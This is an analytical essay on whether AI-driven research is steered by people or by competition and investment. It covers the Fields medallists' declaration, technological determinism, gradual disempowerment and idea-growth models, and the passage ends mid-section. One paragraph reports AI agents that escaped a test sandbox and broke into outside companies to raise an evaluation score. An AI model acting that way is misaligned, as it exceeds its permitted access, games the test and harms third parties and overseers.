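# Is AI-driven research a tool that people direct or an economic process that drives itself?

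## The two models and what would tell them apart

In AI-driven research, AI systems take on work that scientists and mathematicians used to do, from proposing hypotheses and running experiments to writing proofs. By late 2026 such systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the code at some of the companies that build them. People disagree about what steers this work. One view is that the systems are tools, so whoever uses or owns them decides what they work on. The other is that investment and competition between companies determine it, and that a person or firm that held back would mostly just lose its place to someone else.

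Both views appeared in a short exchange in September 2026. On 8 September OpenAI, one of the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models), announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Three days later twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Joseph Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, called the week that ended with the declaration perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics.

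The medallists object to how AI companies use famous unsolved problems as benchmarks. For generations, a solution was good evidence of understanding, because whoever found it had almost certainly developed new methods on the way, and other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those methods until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists write that AI systems can produce a solution without the understanding that used to come with it. Companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited the earlier work behind them, and an idea that no mathematician takes up never really becomes part of the subject. Whether all this helps or harms mathematics will depend in large part, they write, on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology".

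More than 7,000 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, explained his decision not to sign in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026).

The day after the declaration appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) objected in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* that there was "no actual argument" for its sentence about control. He expects the companies to "act like companies", and he thinks the main "action variable" is how well mathematicians adapt. If filling in the understanding that an AI proof leaves out is so important, he argues, mathematicians are free to give status, pay and promotions to the people who do it. He also expects funding for mathematics to rise.

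Cowen is right that the medallists argue at length that the companies' push does harm, but hardly at all that the people running the companies could stop pushing. Remarks by mathematicians on the medallists' own side suggest that stopping might be hard. Howlett reports that Terence Tao, one of the twenty-five, had written two days earlier that companies were "increasingly focused on the race" to build powerful autonomous AI. Michael Harris of Columbia University went further in June, saying in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the labs are in "a competition to the death" and use mathematics to attract the investment they need to survive it. If Harris is right, a lab could still give up on famous theorems, but it would lose a way of raising money.

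But Cowen doesn't argue for his side either. He takes the companies' behaviour as a fact to plan around. He still leaves people plenty of choice, but he places it with the committees that hire and promote mathematicians rather than with the heads of the labs. So the exchange doesn't quite set human choice against undirected economic forces, and testing the two positions requires sharper versions of both.

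### The strongest form of each model

The tool model is the view that AI in research is an instrument whose direction and effects depend on the decisions of those who use or control it. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It describes AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Narayanan and Kapoor also count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal".

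Labs now run agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, so a version of this view that has people approve every step is already out of date. Narayanan set out a better version in a September 2026 note, based on bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the slowest necessary stage of a process, and it limits the whole process however fast the other stages become. Narayanan expects people to hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work between tasks, which is necessary but hard to write down. In this version, people keep control of the process without watching all of it, as long as enough points remain where that work is needed.

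Human review can slow development, so a company in a race has good reason to keep easing that bottleneck, which is exactly where Narayanan wants people to stay. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Its *When AI builds itself* describes one response already in use, a second Claude that checks proposed changes for bugs before they go in. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the argument about competition against OpenAI in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He grants that AI could in theory remain a "mere tool" if its makers designed for that, but thinks competitive pressure makes it almost impossible in practice.

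Narayanan thinks his own view could fail if the loop of recursive self-improvement closes completely, because people's control can then break down. Fortune (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the use of AI models to design and build the next, more capable generation with little human intervention. OpenAI's position on this point is close to Narayanan's. It states that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that it aims to build automated researchers who work under human supervision. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as a claim "that some signal can substitute for human judgment", as when a test score replaces a researcher's opinion. In a partial loop, somebody still has to pick the signal and change it when it misleads, so one way to test the tool model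 is to look for that person.

In the economic-process model, investment, profit and competition set the direction and pace of AI-driven research, whatever individuals prefer. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state this view most boldly in *The future of AI is already written*. They write that humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than the ship's captain people like to picture. Barriers put in the water do not stop the stream from reaching the bottom.

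Most of their case rests on replaceability, the extent to which another person or firm would soon do the same work if one declined to. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. The world would still have had telephones without Bell. Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice between AI that assists workers and agents that replace them. They call it a false choice because the replacements will be far more useful, so somebody will build them. A person still has to be in the room to use a better vacuum cleaner, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The three have a stake in the argument because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. Their essay ends by advertising for engineers.

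The case for this model would be stronger if there were a feedback loop in which AI progress produces the money, research or compute (the computing power used to train or run AI systems) that brings more AI progress. Everyone in the loop could be acting on ordinary motives, such as wanting a bigger budget or a better product, without anyone having chosen where the loop leads.

Both models assume that the systems do roughly what somebody wants. A third possibility is that a system pursues aims nobody gave it. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a security evaluation. OpenAI staff had set the test, but nobody there wanted the agents to pursue the score that way. In *Import AI 431*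 (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. He thinks these systems are "more akin to something grown than something made" and that their makers don't fully understand them. Evidence of this kind would weaken the tool model without helping the economic one much, because such break-ins are useful to neither managers nor markets.

### Single-purpose systems and research agents

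The word "tool" fits some AI systems much better than others. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of system that are both called "AI for science". The first kind is built and trained for a single well-defined class of problem. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, and GNoME looks for stable crystals. People chose the problem, the architecture and the training objective, and the system works within those limits. The second kind is a general-purpose research agent that takes an open problem and finds its own way to a solution. In February 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration to solve a combinatorics problem that he had worked on for weeks.

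Jeannot calls this a difference in kind. That seems right about method but less clearly right about steering, because Knuth still chose the problem. A project at Anthropic shows the same split on a larger scale. People picked an open question, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rubric. Claude agents then proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played.

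The tool model is therefore close to true by construction for AlphaFold, at least once someone has decided to build it. The two models differ mainly over research agents. People's role in that research has shrunk to choosing the goal and judging the result, and it is an open question how freely they make those choices.

### Four questions at three levels

Steering research means being able to choose the problems, set the pace, decide what is released, or stop the work. Who holds each of these powers depends on whether we look at an individual user, a company, or all the companies together.

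Who chooses the problems depends on the level. A user types in whatever question they like. A company decides which questions get its largest runs, and its reasons may differ from a mathematician's. According to Scientific American, mathematicians look for questions likely to yield new techniques, while companies may prefer ones that show off their models. At the top level, some problems get priority without anyone drawing up a list. Jeannot's example is the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to put AI agents at the centre of research in its national laboratories. Its priorities include energy, materials and biology but not climate science, an omission Jeannot attributes to the politics of the administration that designed it. A few identifiable people made that decision, but Jeannot expects its effect to outlast them, which would turn a choice people made into a process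 that continues without them. Once most research runs on such infrastructure, questions outside its agenda become slower to work on and harder to fund, even though no one has forbidden them.

Control over pace also depends on whether we consider a user, a single lab or the labs together. A user can close the laptop. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the July break-in forced the company to pause its own model training, so a single lab can at least stop for a while. For the labs together, OpenAI has argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", which suggests that it doesn't claim full control over its own pace. The same document, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, predicts that AI-accelerated development will "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations".

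Releasing a result means choosing its form as well as its timing. A lab can publish a bare formal proof, in which a program such as Lean can check every step, or wait until someone has written an account that people can learn from. The medallists care a great deal about this choice. But a lab that waits risks being beaten by a rival who is nearly finished.

A company can switch off its own machines, but its rivals' machines will keep running. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, signed a statement on this problem (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to SiliconANGLE, the signatories say those tools don't yet exist. Many of them would ordinarily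 be considered the people in control of the technology, yet they were asking for the means to control its pace.

The Navier–Stokes result shows that people can direct a research project while nobody directs the race it belongs to. OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents, Kakaes writes in *Transformation*. They also carried key ideas from one team of agents to another, one of the researchers says in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, came forward with rival work. By then AI companies had been "fixated" on mathematics for more than a year, according to Scientific American. Nobody planned for the two efforts to arrive in the same week or decided, for the industry as a whole, that so much computing power should go into prize problems.

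Research as a whole can also go wrong without a race. Narayanan points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. He thinks AI makes this worse because everyone consults the same or similar models, so their ideas become more alike.

### What each model predicts

The two models make nearly the same predictions about a single user. In both, a person can direct an agent to work on a problem, so even many well-directed sessions can't show which model is right. Their predictions differ for individual companies, and differ most for companies as a group.

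| Question | Tool model predicts | Would count against it | Economic-process model predicts | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problems? | Topics follow what users and lab leaders value, and differ from lab to lab | Labs whose leaders want different things work on the same problems | Labs converge on whatever attracts money | Labs keep spending heavily on problems that bring neither revenue nor publicity |
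| Who sets the pace? | A lab that wants to slow down can, and survives | Leaders who call for a slowdown keep speeding up | Pace tracks investment and rivals' progress | A lab slows for long and keeps its funding and its place |
| Who decides what is released? | Labs hold back results they think harmful, even at a cost | Rivals' announcements settle the timing | Results come out once they pay or once a rival is close | A lab withholds a valuable result and no rival publishes it |
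| Who could stop the work? | Owners or governments halt a line of work and it stays halted | The same work soon resumes elsewhere | A halt in one place moves the work to another | A halt holds everywhere for years, though the work would have paid |

Much of the evidence won't distinguish between the two models. If a lab's leaders want to solve famous problems and investors also reward them for it, both models predict the same behaviour. The informative cases are those where what people wanted differed from what brought in money.

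Each model can also avoid being proved wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the normal-technology view "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement. He states this limit openly, but it means that a failure of human control could be treated as the end of the period the view covers, when it should count as an error in the view. Barnett and colleagues have a bigger problem. They admit that the world has so far refused to clone people, but reply that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. They allow that delay and regulation may be possible, and deny only that humanity can give up a transformative technology permanently. Because this forecast has no deadline, no delay, however long, could prove it wrong. Yet for the people alive at the time, delaying a technology by ten years would be a substantial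 degree of control over it.

The argument about nuclear power is more helpful. It holds that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job nearly as cheaply, while nuclear weapons spread because they had no substitute. Applied to research, this gives the economic-process model a prediction that the paper doesn't make. A lab that needs a showpiece can find one outside pure mathematics, so mathematicians might talk companies out of attacking particular theorems without the companies giving up much. Automating AI research itself has no obvious substitute, so if the model is right, persuasion should have almost no effect there.

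## Arguments from philosophy, history and the mathematicians' debate

The economic-process model is a recent version of an old idea, technological determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In a weaker form, society has some effect on technology, but technology keeps most of the momentum. The essay *Water Above the Ocean* says that scholars of technology tend to use the term as an insult, but it accepts the label. Defenders of the older versions were often more careful than recent ones about what they considered fixed.

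### Technology that seems to run itself

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean efficient methods of every kind, including ways of organising people. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) quotes Ellul's claim that technique has become "a reality in itself, self-sufficient", with its own laws. Taken literally, that is strong determinism, but the reasoning behind it is milder. Western societies prize innovation and have built institutions to produce it, but people no longer take responsibility for where it leads, so technology comes to look as if it runs itself. UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, university course notes on the subject, also argues that people have given up this responsibility. In a foreword quoted in Reason's *The Technological Society*, Ellul wrote that he wasn't trying to show that people are determined.

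Ellul gives the economic-process model less support than his reputation suggests, because people who have given up responsibility can in principle take it back. The model depends on the stronger claim that they would fail if they tried.

Winner noticed that scholars talk about technological change in two ways. They describe industrialisation as a force that sweeps everything along, but they also credit it to people like James Watt, who made choices at every step. They can't be using "industrialisation" merely as shorthand for many free decisions, because they also say that the process has a momentum beyond anyone's will. But Winner doesn't accept every claim about momentum. The historian Henry Adams saw that the power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and declared a law of acceleration that no human effort could resist. Winner replies that population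 growth, new industrial cities and the closing of the American frontier explain the coal figures better. Anyone who extends a graph of AI compute into the 2030s and calls the result inevitable makes the same mistake as Adams, because the growth comes from investment decisions that people could make differently.

Winner's own idea is closer to drift. According to the UMSL notes, he thinks people may control individual developments, but nobody controls innovation as a whole. Unplanned consequences pile up and everyone adapts to them. He therefore proposed asking "What governs?" instead of "Who governs?", in a passage reprinted in *Reframing Technocracy*. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have (Mars Hill Audio, *Book excerpt*). This is awkward for the tool model, because a scientist who gradually comes to prefer the questions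 an AI agent can answer would sincerely report having chosen them.

### A fixed order of inventions

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technologies have to arrive in a particular order. He thought no society could reach the steam-mill without going through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity. His evidence was that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, that big leaps are rare, and that scientists can often predict the general direction of technology decades ahead. He attributed these patterns to two constraints, what people know and what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but an engine that produced power cheaply had to wait until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

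Heilbroner called this evidence suggestive and admitted that he knew of no empirical studies to test it. He then raised objections to his own view. Some societies invent much more than others, and nobody knows quite why. What people invent depends partly on what their society rewards. A labour-saving machine won't find buyers where labour is cheap. He finally recommended "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, as a view of how machines affect social relations.

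Heilbroner's last step is the most useful one for AI research. He argues that technological change feels like an outside force in a particular period of history, when markets have freed invention and the institutions that could guide it are still rudimentary. If he is right, the economic-process model could be true today and stop being true once governments have built enough control. In 1967 he thought society's surrender to market forces was already declining. The present race between privately funded labs suggests that this judgment was at best premature.

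He also didn't explain what happens to a society that doesn't conform. Allan Dafoe supplied a mechanism in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. When societies and firms compete, those that adopt more powerful technology win wars and markets, and the others copy them or lose out, even if nobody wants the result. Nineteenth-century China fits this well. According to Winner, places that opposed modern technology began to develop only after a colonial power had broken the opposition or an upheaval had brought in leaders who favoured it. Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales, since an engineer may have plenty of freedom inside a system that competition constrains.

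Selection like this requires rivals and serious consequences for losing to them. *Water Above the Ocean* points out that the Amish still exist, though in a feudal age a more efficient neighbour would have conquered them. The frontier labs probably have less freedom than the Amish to ignore competition, because there are only a few of them, they need to keep raising large sums, and investors can compare their latest models within days. If Dafoe's mechanism works anywhere, it should work on them. But it would stop working if every lab faced the same limit at the same time, because none would then gain on the others. The argument therefore implies that a government, or several acting together, has more power over the process than any single lab does.

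### From "someone would have invented it" to "it was bound to happen"

Barnett and colleagues cite other cases of simultaneous invention besides the telephone. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom they quote, thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, cotton clothing and the concept of zero.

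Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once the prerequisites exist, several people usually make the same invention within a few years.
2. So if one inventor declines, another soon makes it.
3. So no inventor's choice changes what humanity ends up with.
4. So the course of technology is already fixed, whatever anyone prefers.

We can reasonably infer from the historical pattern that inventors are replaceable, at least when many people are trying to invent the same thing. But Heilbroner conceded that "simultaneity" is an impressionistic notion, and lists of double inventions leave out ideas that somebody could have had but nobody did.

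The bigger problem is that the future need not be fixed just because inventors are replaceable. Hall and Héroult both lived where cheap aluminium would sell. Their simultaneous discovery of the same process suggests that, given this demand, somebody else would have found it without them. It doesn't show what would have happened if the demand had been different. Similarly, evidence that AI researchers, or even whole labs, are replaceable can't show that changing the rewards for all of them would be useless.

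Heilbroner's example of interchangeable parts separates the two claims. The French introduced the system first, and the English later introduced it independently. It did not take root in either country, because governments showed little interest and the market offered little stimulus. It succeeded in America, where it had government support, labour was expensive and no guild traditions stood in the way. The system was a clear case of multiple discovery, but neither the timing nor the use followed from the discovery.

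How people use an invention seems to vary even more. According to *technological inevitability* (2008), a blog post about historians of technology, Thomas Hughes's history of electric power shows that the same scientific discoveries allowed several different sets of machines. The grain elevators and futures market of nineteenth-century Chicago were also one solution among several that would have worked about as well. *No True Scotland* collects cases where premodern societies diverged surprisingly to argue that technology can develop along more paths than people assume, though its writer worries about how much we can learn from such cases about the modern era. We may learn little from them about AI, where a handful of companies use similar methods and buy similar chips.

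Even when the outcome is the same, people can reach it in very different ways, and the difference can matter greatly. *Water Above the Ocean* gives the example of the British Empire, which was probably going to lose its colonies. America won its freedom quickly, Canada and Australia got theirs through a slow transfer of power, and independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Jedlička borrows an image for this kind of choice from Alex Roland's work on military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to go through it.

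On timing, Barnett and colleagues give an example from AI itself. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years later, in 2022. But the compute was available because people had paid for the chips, so the example shows how fast a lab can move after that investment, without showing that anyone had to make it.

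They also cite failed attempts at control. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. In both cases, a government was trying to keep others from getting a technology that already existed. That is harder than declining to fund an invention, so these failures are better evidence about stopping the spread of AI than about who decides to build it.

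Barnett and colleagues themselves leave the timing open, since they describe a choice between hastening the revolution and waiting for others to start it. *Water Above the Ocean* concludes that people who hasten it owe everyone a justification and shouldn't pretend they have no choice. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago thinks that people can also choose the direction, by developing some technologies before others.

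A narrower but still important claim survives. A researcher or lab that turns down an obvious and lucrative result probably won't stop others from producing it. The Navier–Stokes announcement looks like an example, since a rival effort surfaced the night before.

### Losing influence without anyone taking it

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doesn't depend on any particular invention being inevitable. It starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, so it has more reason to care about them than one funded by oil.

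If AI did most of the work, people would lose the influence they had from being needed. Firms and governments that insisted on keeping people involved would fall behind those that didn't. These losses would also reinforce one another, because a company that got rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. On this argument, humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seeking power and without anyone planning it.

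Kulveit and colleagues mention research only as a domain where a similar argument would work, but that argument is easy to construct. Anyone who wanted new mathematics used to need people who understood mathematics, so paying for results also paid for understanding. The Fields medallists' complaint is more or less that this is no longer true. One of the paper's mechanisms, anticipatory disinvestment, fits research especially well. People stop spending years on a skill when they expect machines to have it soon, and the resulting shortage makes the machines more necessary. A student who skips a doctorate because of what AI might do by graduation already contributes to that shortage.

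Even if people noticed the problem and tried to stop it, Kulveit and colleagues argue, the obvious remedies would tend to move it elsewhere. For example, if the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, citizens depend on the state, which no longer depends on them. Jedlička finds this picture too one-sided, because all the feedback in it makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people, Jedlička argues, respond to what they think is happening. A run can bring down a sound bank if enough customers believe it is about to fail, and fear of AI could similarly set off a major social conflict before AI itself has done much damage.

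That is a fair criticism, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and give reasons to expect it to fail. Expectations can also have the opposite effect, since anticipatory disinvestment is a response to an expectation. For research, the disagreement is about whether opposition changes what labs do or only what people say about them. Kulveit and colleagues are not fatalistic, either. Their proposals include tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make, which would be pointless if the outcome were already settled. Still, they say plainly that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

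### Choosing how to use the tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on the delay between inventing a method and putting it to use. They expect that building applications and reorganising work around them will take decades, as happened with electricity, and that people can shape the technology in the meantime. This is a good argument about hospitals and courts, but it is weaker for research on AI, where the lab that invents a method can start using it the same day.

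In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika of Google say that AI can be a tool for automation or for collaboration, depending on how people build and use it. Automation tools, such as dishwashers, do a job without oversight, while collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, are useful only to someone with the relevant expertise. Autor and Manyika argue that where AI can't yet do an expert's whole job, a tool built to replace the expert will also be a bad assistant, so designers should build for collaboration.

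They have decent evidence for this. In a 2024 experiment at MIT, radiologists worked with CheXpert, an AI tool that was better than two-thirds of them at reading scans. Their diagnoses didn't improve on average, because they often overrode the tool when its confidence was high and deferred to it when its confidence was low. Pilots have fared better with heads-up displays, which project flight data into their line of sight without flying the plane. Airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when an automatic system does the landing.

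But the argument depends on full automation being out of reach. Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that it probably would be for most of the next decade, but for proving theorems that forecast failed after about a year. They also grant that collaboration isn't better in itself, and that nobody should want to collaborate with a car's gearbox, for example. So they give a lab no reason to hold back where automation does work, which brings their position closer to that of Barnett and colleagues.

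Their cautionary tale about too much automation has a similar problem. In 1984, General Motors opened a "factory of the future", where robots put Buick bumpers on Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. It closed the factory in 1992. The company seems to have given up on the robots because they didn't work, which the economic-process model also predicts.

According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, "we are still driving the story", and the fate of AI depends on the uses that people design for it. But "we" includes both the people who design a research agent and the people who use it, who usually work for different organisations and may want different things from it.

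### Deciding what matters, and owning the compute

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Princeton's Mark Braverman (2026) gives an argument for human control that could hold even if research were fully automated. Most true theorems have no direct practical use, and what makes one important is that people care about it. For decades mathematicians could mostly judge work by whether it solved a notoriously hard problem. That test no longer works now that machines produce proofs on demand. So people have to decide openly which questions are worth asking, and although a machine can help them explore, it can't decide what matters to them.

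Braverman doesn't mind if outsiders call this moving the goalposts, because he thinks doing so is part of the job. Nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating if they marked down gold after someone discovered alchemy. He is more worried about mathematicians who talk as if their irrelevance were settled, because resignation spreads and leaves them with less energy to steer the field. He also thinks society will need many numerate people to keep humans in charge of the machines.

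Mathematicians can presumably decide what their own field values, but that decision may or may not influence the companies that own the compute. It might do so through prestige. A lab gains from solving a famous problem because mathematicians have treated it as important for decades. If they stopped, labs would gain less from solving such problems and have less reason to pursue the next one. But investors and newspapers may take years to notice that specialists have changed their minds. And the roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians whom Braverman counts in the US have little influence over research on AI itself, except as people the labs might like to hire.

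In *Mathematics and the LLM* (2026), the Toronto mathematician Marco Gualtieri calls the language model a remarkable new tool and can imagine it leading to a more ambitious mathematics. He objects to the companies that own the models. He argues that Bell Labs and the Human Genome Project added to public science, whereas the AI labs want to privatise scientific inquiry and sell it back by subscription. He wants open models with open training data, and compute that isn't concentrated in private hands. He expects governments to break up, regulate or partly nationalise the companies, and hopes that mathematicians will keep their independence until then. He holds up Alexander Grothendieck as an example to follow. Grothendieck resigned his professorship in 1970 after discovering that 5% of his institute's operating funds came from the French defence ministry.

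Gualtieri asserts the labs' motives more than he documents them, but his logic is sound. If whoever owns a tool controls it, people who want to steer it have to change who owns it or what the owners may do. That makes the tool model depend on governments, which are racing each other. Jedlička observes that the current US administration treats the industry as critical to military dominance, while China is putting vast state resources into AI, partly for military ends. Moving compute from companies to governments might therefore change who steers AI without slowing its development.

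### What mathematicians reward

Some mathematicians blame their own profession for much of the damage. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU, writes in Proofs and Prompts that nobody should be surprised when giant corporations have commercial aims. Doğan thinks the medallists missed a chance to discuss the incentives that mathematicians set for themselves. Departments count papers and citations, and young researchers hear "publish or perish" before their careers begin. Doğan argues that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for being extremely good at producing it.

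*The fall of the theorem economy* (David Bessis, 2026) gives this reward system its name. Bessis, who left research mathematics more than fifteen years ago, remembers unwritten rules that definitions earn nothing, that explaining other people's work counts against you, and that the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. His evidence comes partly from his own career. He thinks his better work was a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. The definitions later appeared in a 700-page book, but it was another paper, which used one of them to settle a classical conjecture, that permanently raised his standing.

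He also describes a case in which nobody took over his work. Shortly before a conference talk, he saw how to prove what he now considers his best theorem, and he put it in a remark at the bottom of his last slide. He never wrote up the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would, but nobody did, and he now thinks that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's incentive. The theorem was within reach and other people knew about it, so it seems that researchers are replaceable only when someone else can still get credit for the work.

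Álvaro Gutiérrez, a doctoral student at Bristol, argues in *A critique of the mathematical economy* (2026) that comparing theorems with money is too simple. He borrows from the labour theory of value, in which a thing's value is the labour time that society needs to produce it. He counts definitions, examples and conjectures as commodities, along with theorems. In his account, each has a true value, which depends on how long an average mathematician would need to come up with it, and a use value, which grows as later work builds on it. Mathematicians turn these commodities into careers through good referee reports, prizes and letters of recommendation. An open conjecture can accumulate use value for decades, and whoever proves it takes over part of that value.

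On this account, AI lowers a proof's true value by reducing the labour it takes, but doesn't change how useful the proof is to later work. The account also helps explain why labs like old problems. A company that proves a famous conjecture gains the prestige that generations of mathematicians have given the problem.

Together, these writers suggest a third position, that mathematicians set the target AI labs pursue and could change it. Labs aim at what mathematicians honour, which is the first proof of a hard old problem. This explains the choice of problems better than the pace, which depends on money from outside the field. Mathematicians also still face competition. A doctoral student can't risk spending time on textbooks while hiring committees count theorems, and no individual mathematician decides which work is rewarded. But the people who do decide sit on committees that can meet and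 vote, while the investors behind the AI labs have no comparable body.

Such committees would still have to agree on what to reward, and Gowers's reasons for not signing the medallists' declaration suggest that this won't be easy. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But he says that some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, others solve problems mainly to understand, and the rest fall everywhere in between. He doesn't want to tell a large fraction of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to some models but has never paid him. His group in Cambridge studies how people find proofs in order to teach computers to do it, and it has lost one of its main motivations now that language models can prove interesting theorems without those insights.

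Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, would rather let the profession's values change. He replies in Proofs and Prompts that ideas of understanding, and even of what counts as a valid proof, have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. Measuring longitude was once a great scientific problem with great rewards, and nobody regrets that GPS now does it for everyone.

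Nguyen's employer stands to gain if mathematicians agree with him, but that doesn't make him wrong, and he is right about the history. The longitude comparison works because sailors wanted to know their position, which GPS gives them, but a mathematician who wants to know why something is true can't learn that from a proof nobody can follow. Nguyen answers that a "village of mathematicians" can interpret what the machines produce, and that having to choose what to interpret may teach them what is worth understanding. That could happen, but it depends on somebody paying the mathematicians to do this work.

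### Questions that need evidence

If most mathematicians come to share Nguyen's view over the next ten years, it might be because they thought it over and changed their minds, or because they adjusted their aims to what the machines supply, which Winner called reverse adaptation. Their papers and hiring could look the same in either case, and we couldn't determine by philosophical argument which had happened.

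Other disagreements depend on facts that nobody can establish by reasoning alone. Replaceability depends partly on how long a second lab would take to publish the same work. Holding back achieves almost nothing if the delay is a week, but a lot if it is five years. We can't infer the delay for AI labs in 2026 from the cases of aluminium in 1886 and jet engines in 1937. We also can't work out from Dafoe's argument how much funding a cautious lab would lose, or how soon.

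The pace of AI progress is especially hard to reason about. In April 2026, Bessis described a "nuclear scenario" in which an AI lab would prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, he recounts that by 18 November he expected a proof possibly as early as 2027 or 2028, and that 40% of the 763 respondents to his online poll expected one by the end of 2027. Two days later, Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof.

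## Economic models of research, competition and feedback

Economists have written equations for the pace of research, and some include the feedback loop that the economic-process model depends on. We can use these equations to work out how strong the loop has to be before progress speeds up, and what could weaken it.

### Ideas that help produce more ideas

In a common formula, the number of new ideas per year is δ·S^λ·A^φ, where S is research effort, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort yields about 52% more new ideas instead of 100%. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help, as a new instrument does, and negative if they have used up the easy ideas.

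As long as people do the research, S can't grow much faster than the population and research budgets. But suppose AI does the research, and each advance lets a lab run proportionally more or better AI researchers. Then S grows in proportion to A, and the number of new ideas per year is a constant times A^(λ+φ). Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ+φ is above 1, growth speeds up as ideas accumulate, and if it is below 1, growth slows.

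If λ and φ are both 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes a year, the growth rate rises by about 15% with each doubling, so the second takes about ten and a half months. Ten doublings, which multiply the stock of ideas by about a thousand, take less than six years. In theory, infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. If φ is 0.2 instead, the exponents add up to 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The tenth takes three and a half years, and all ten take about twenty. A thousandfold increase in twenty years would still be extraordinary, but the feedback loop would weaken throughout.

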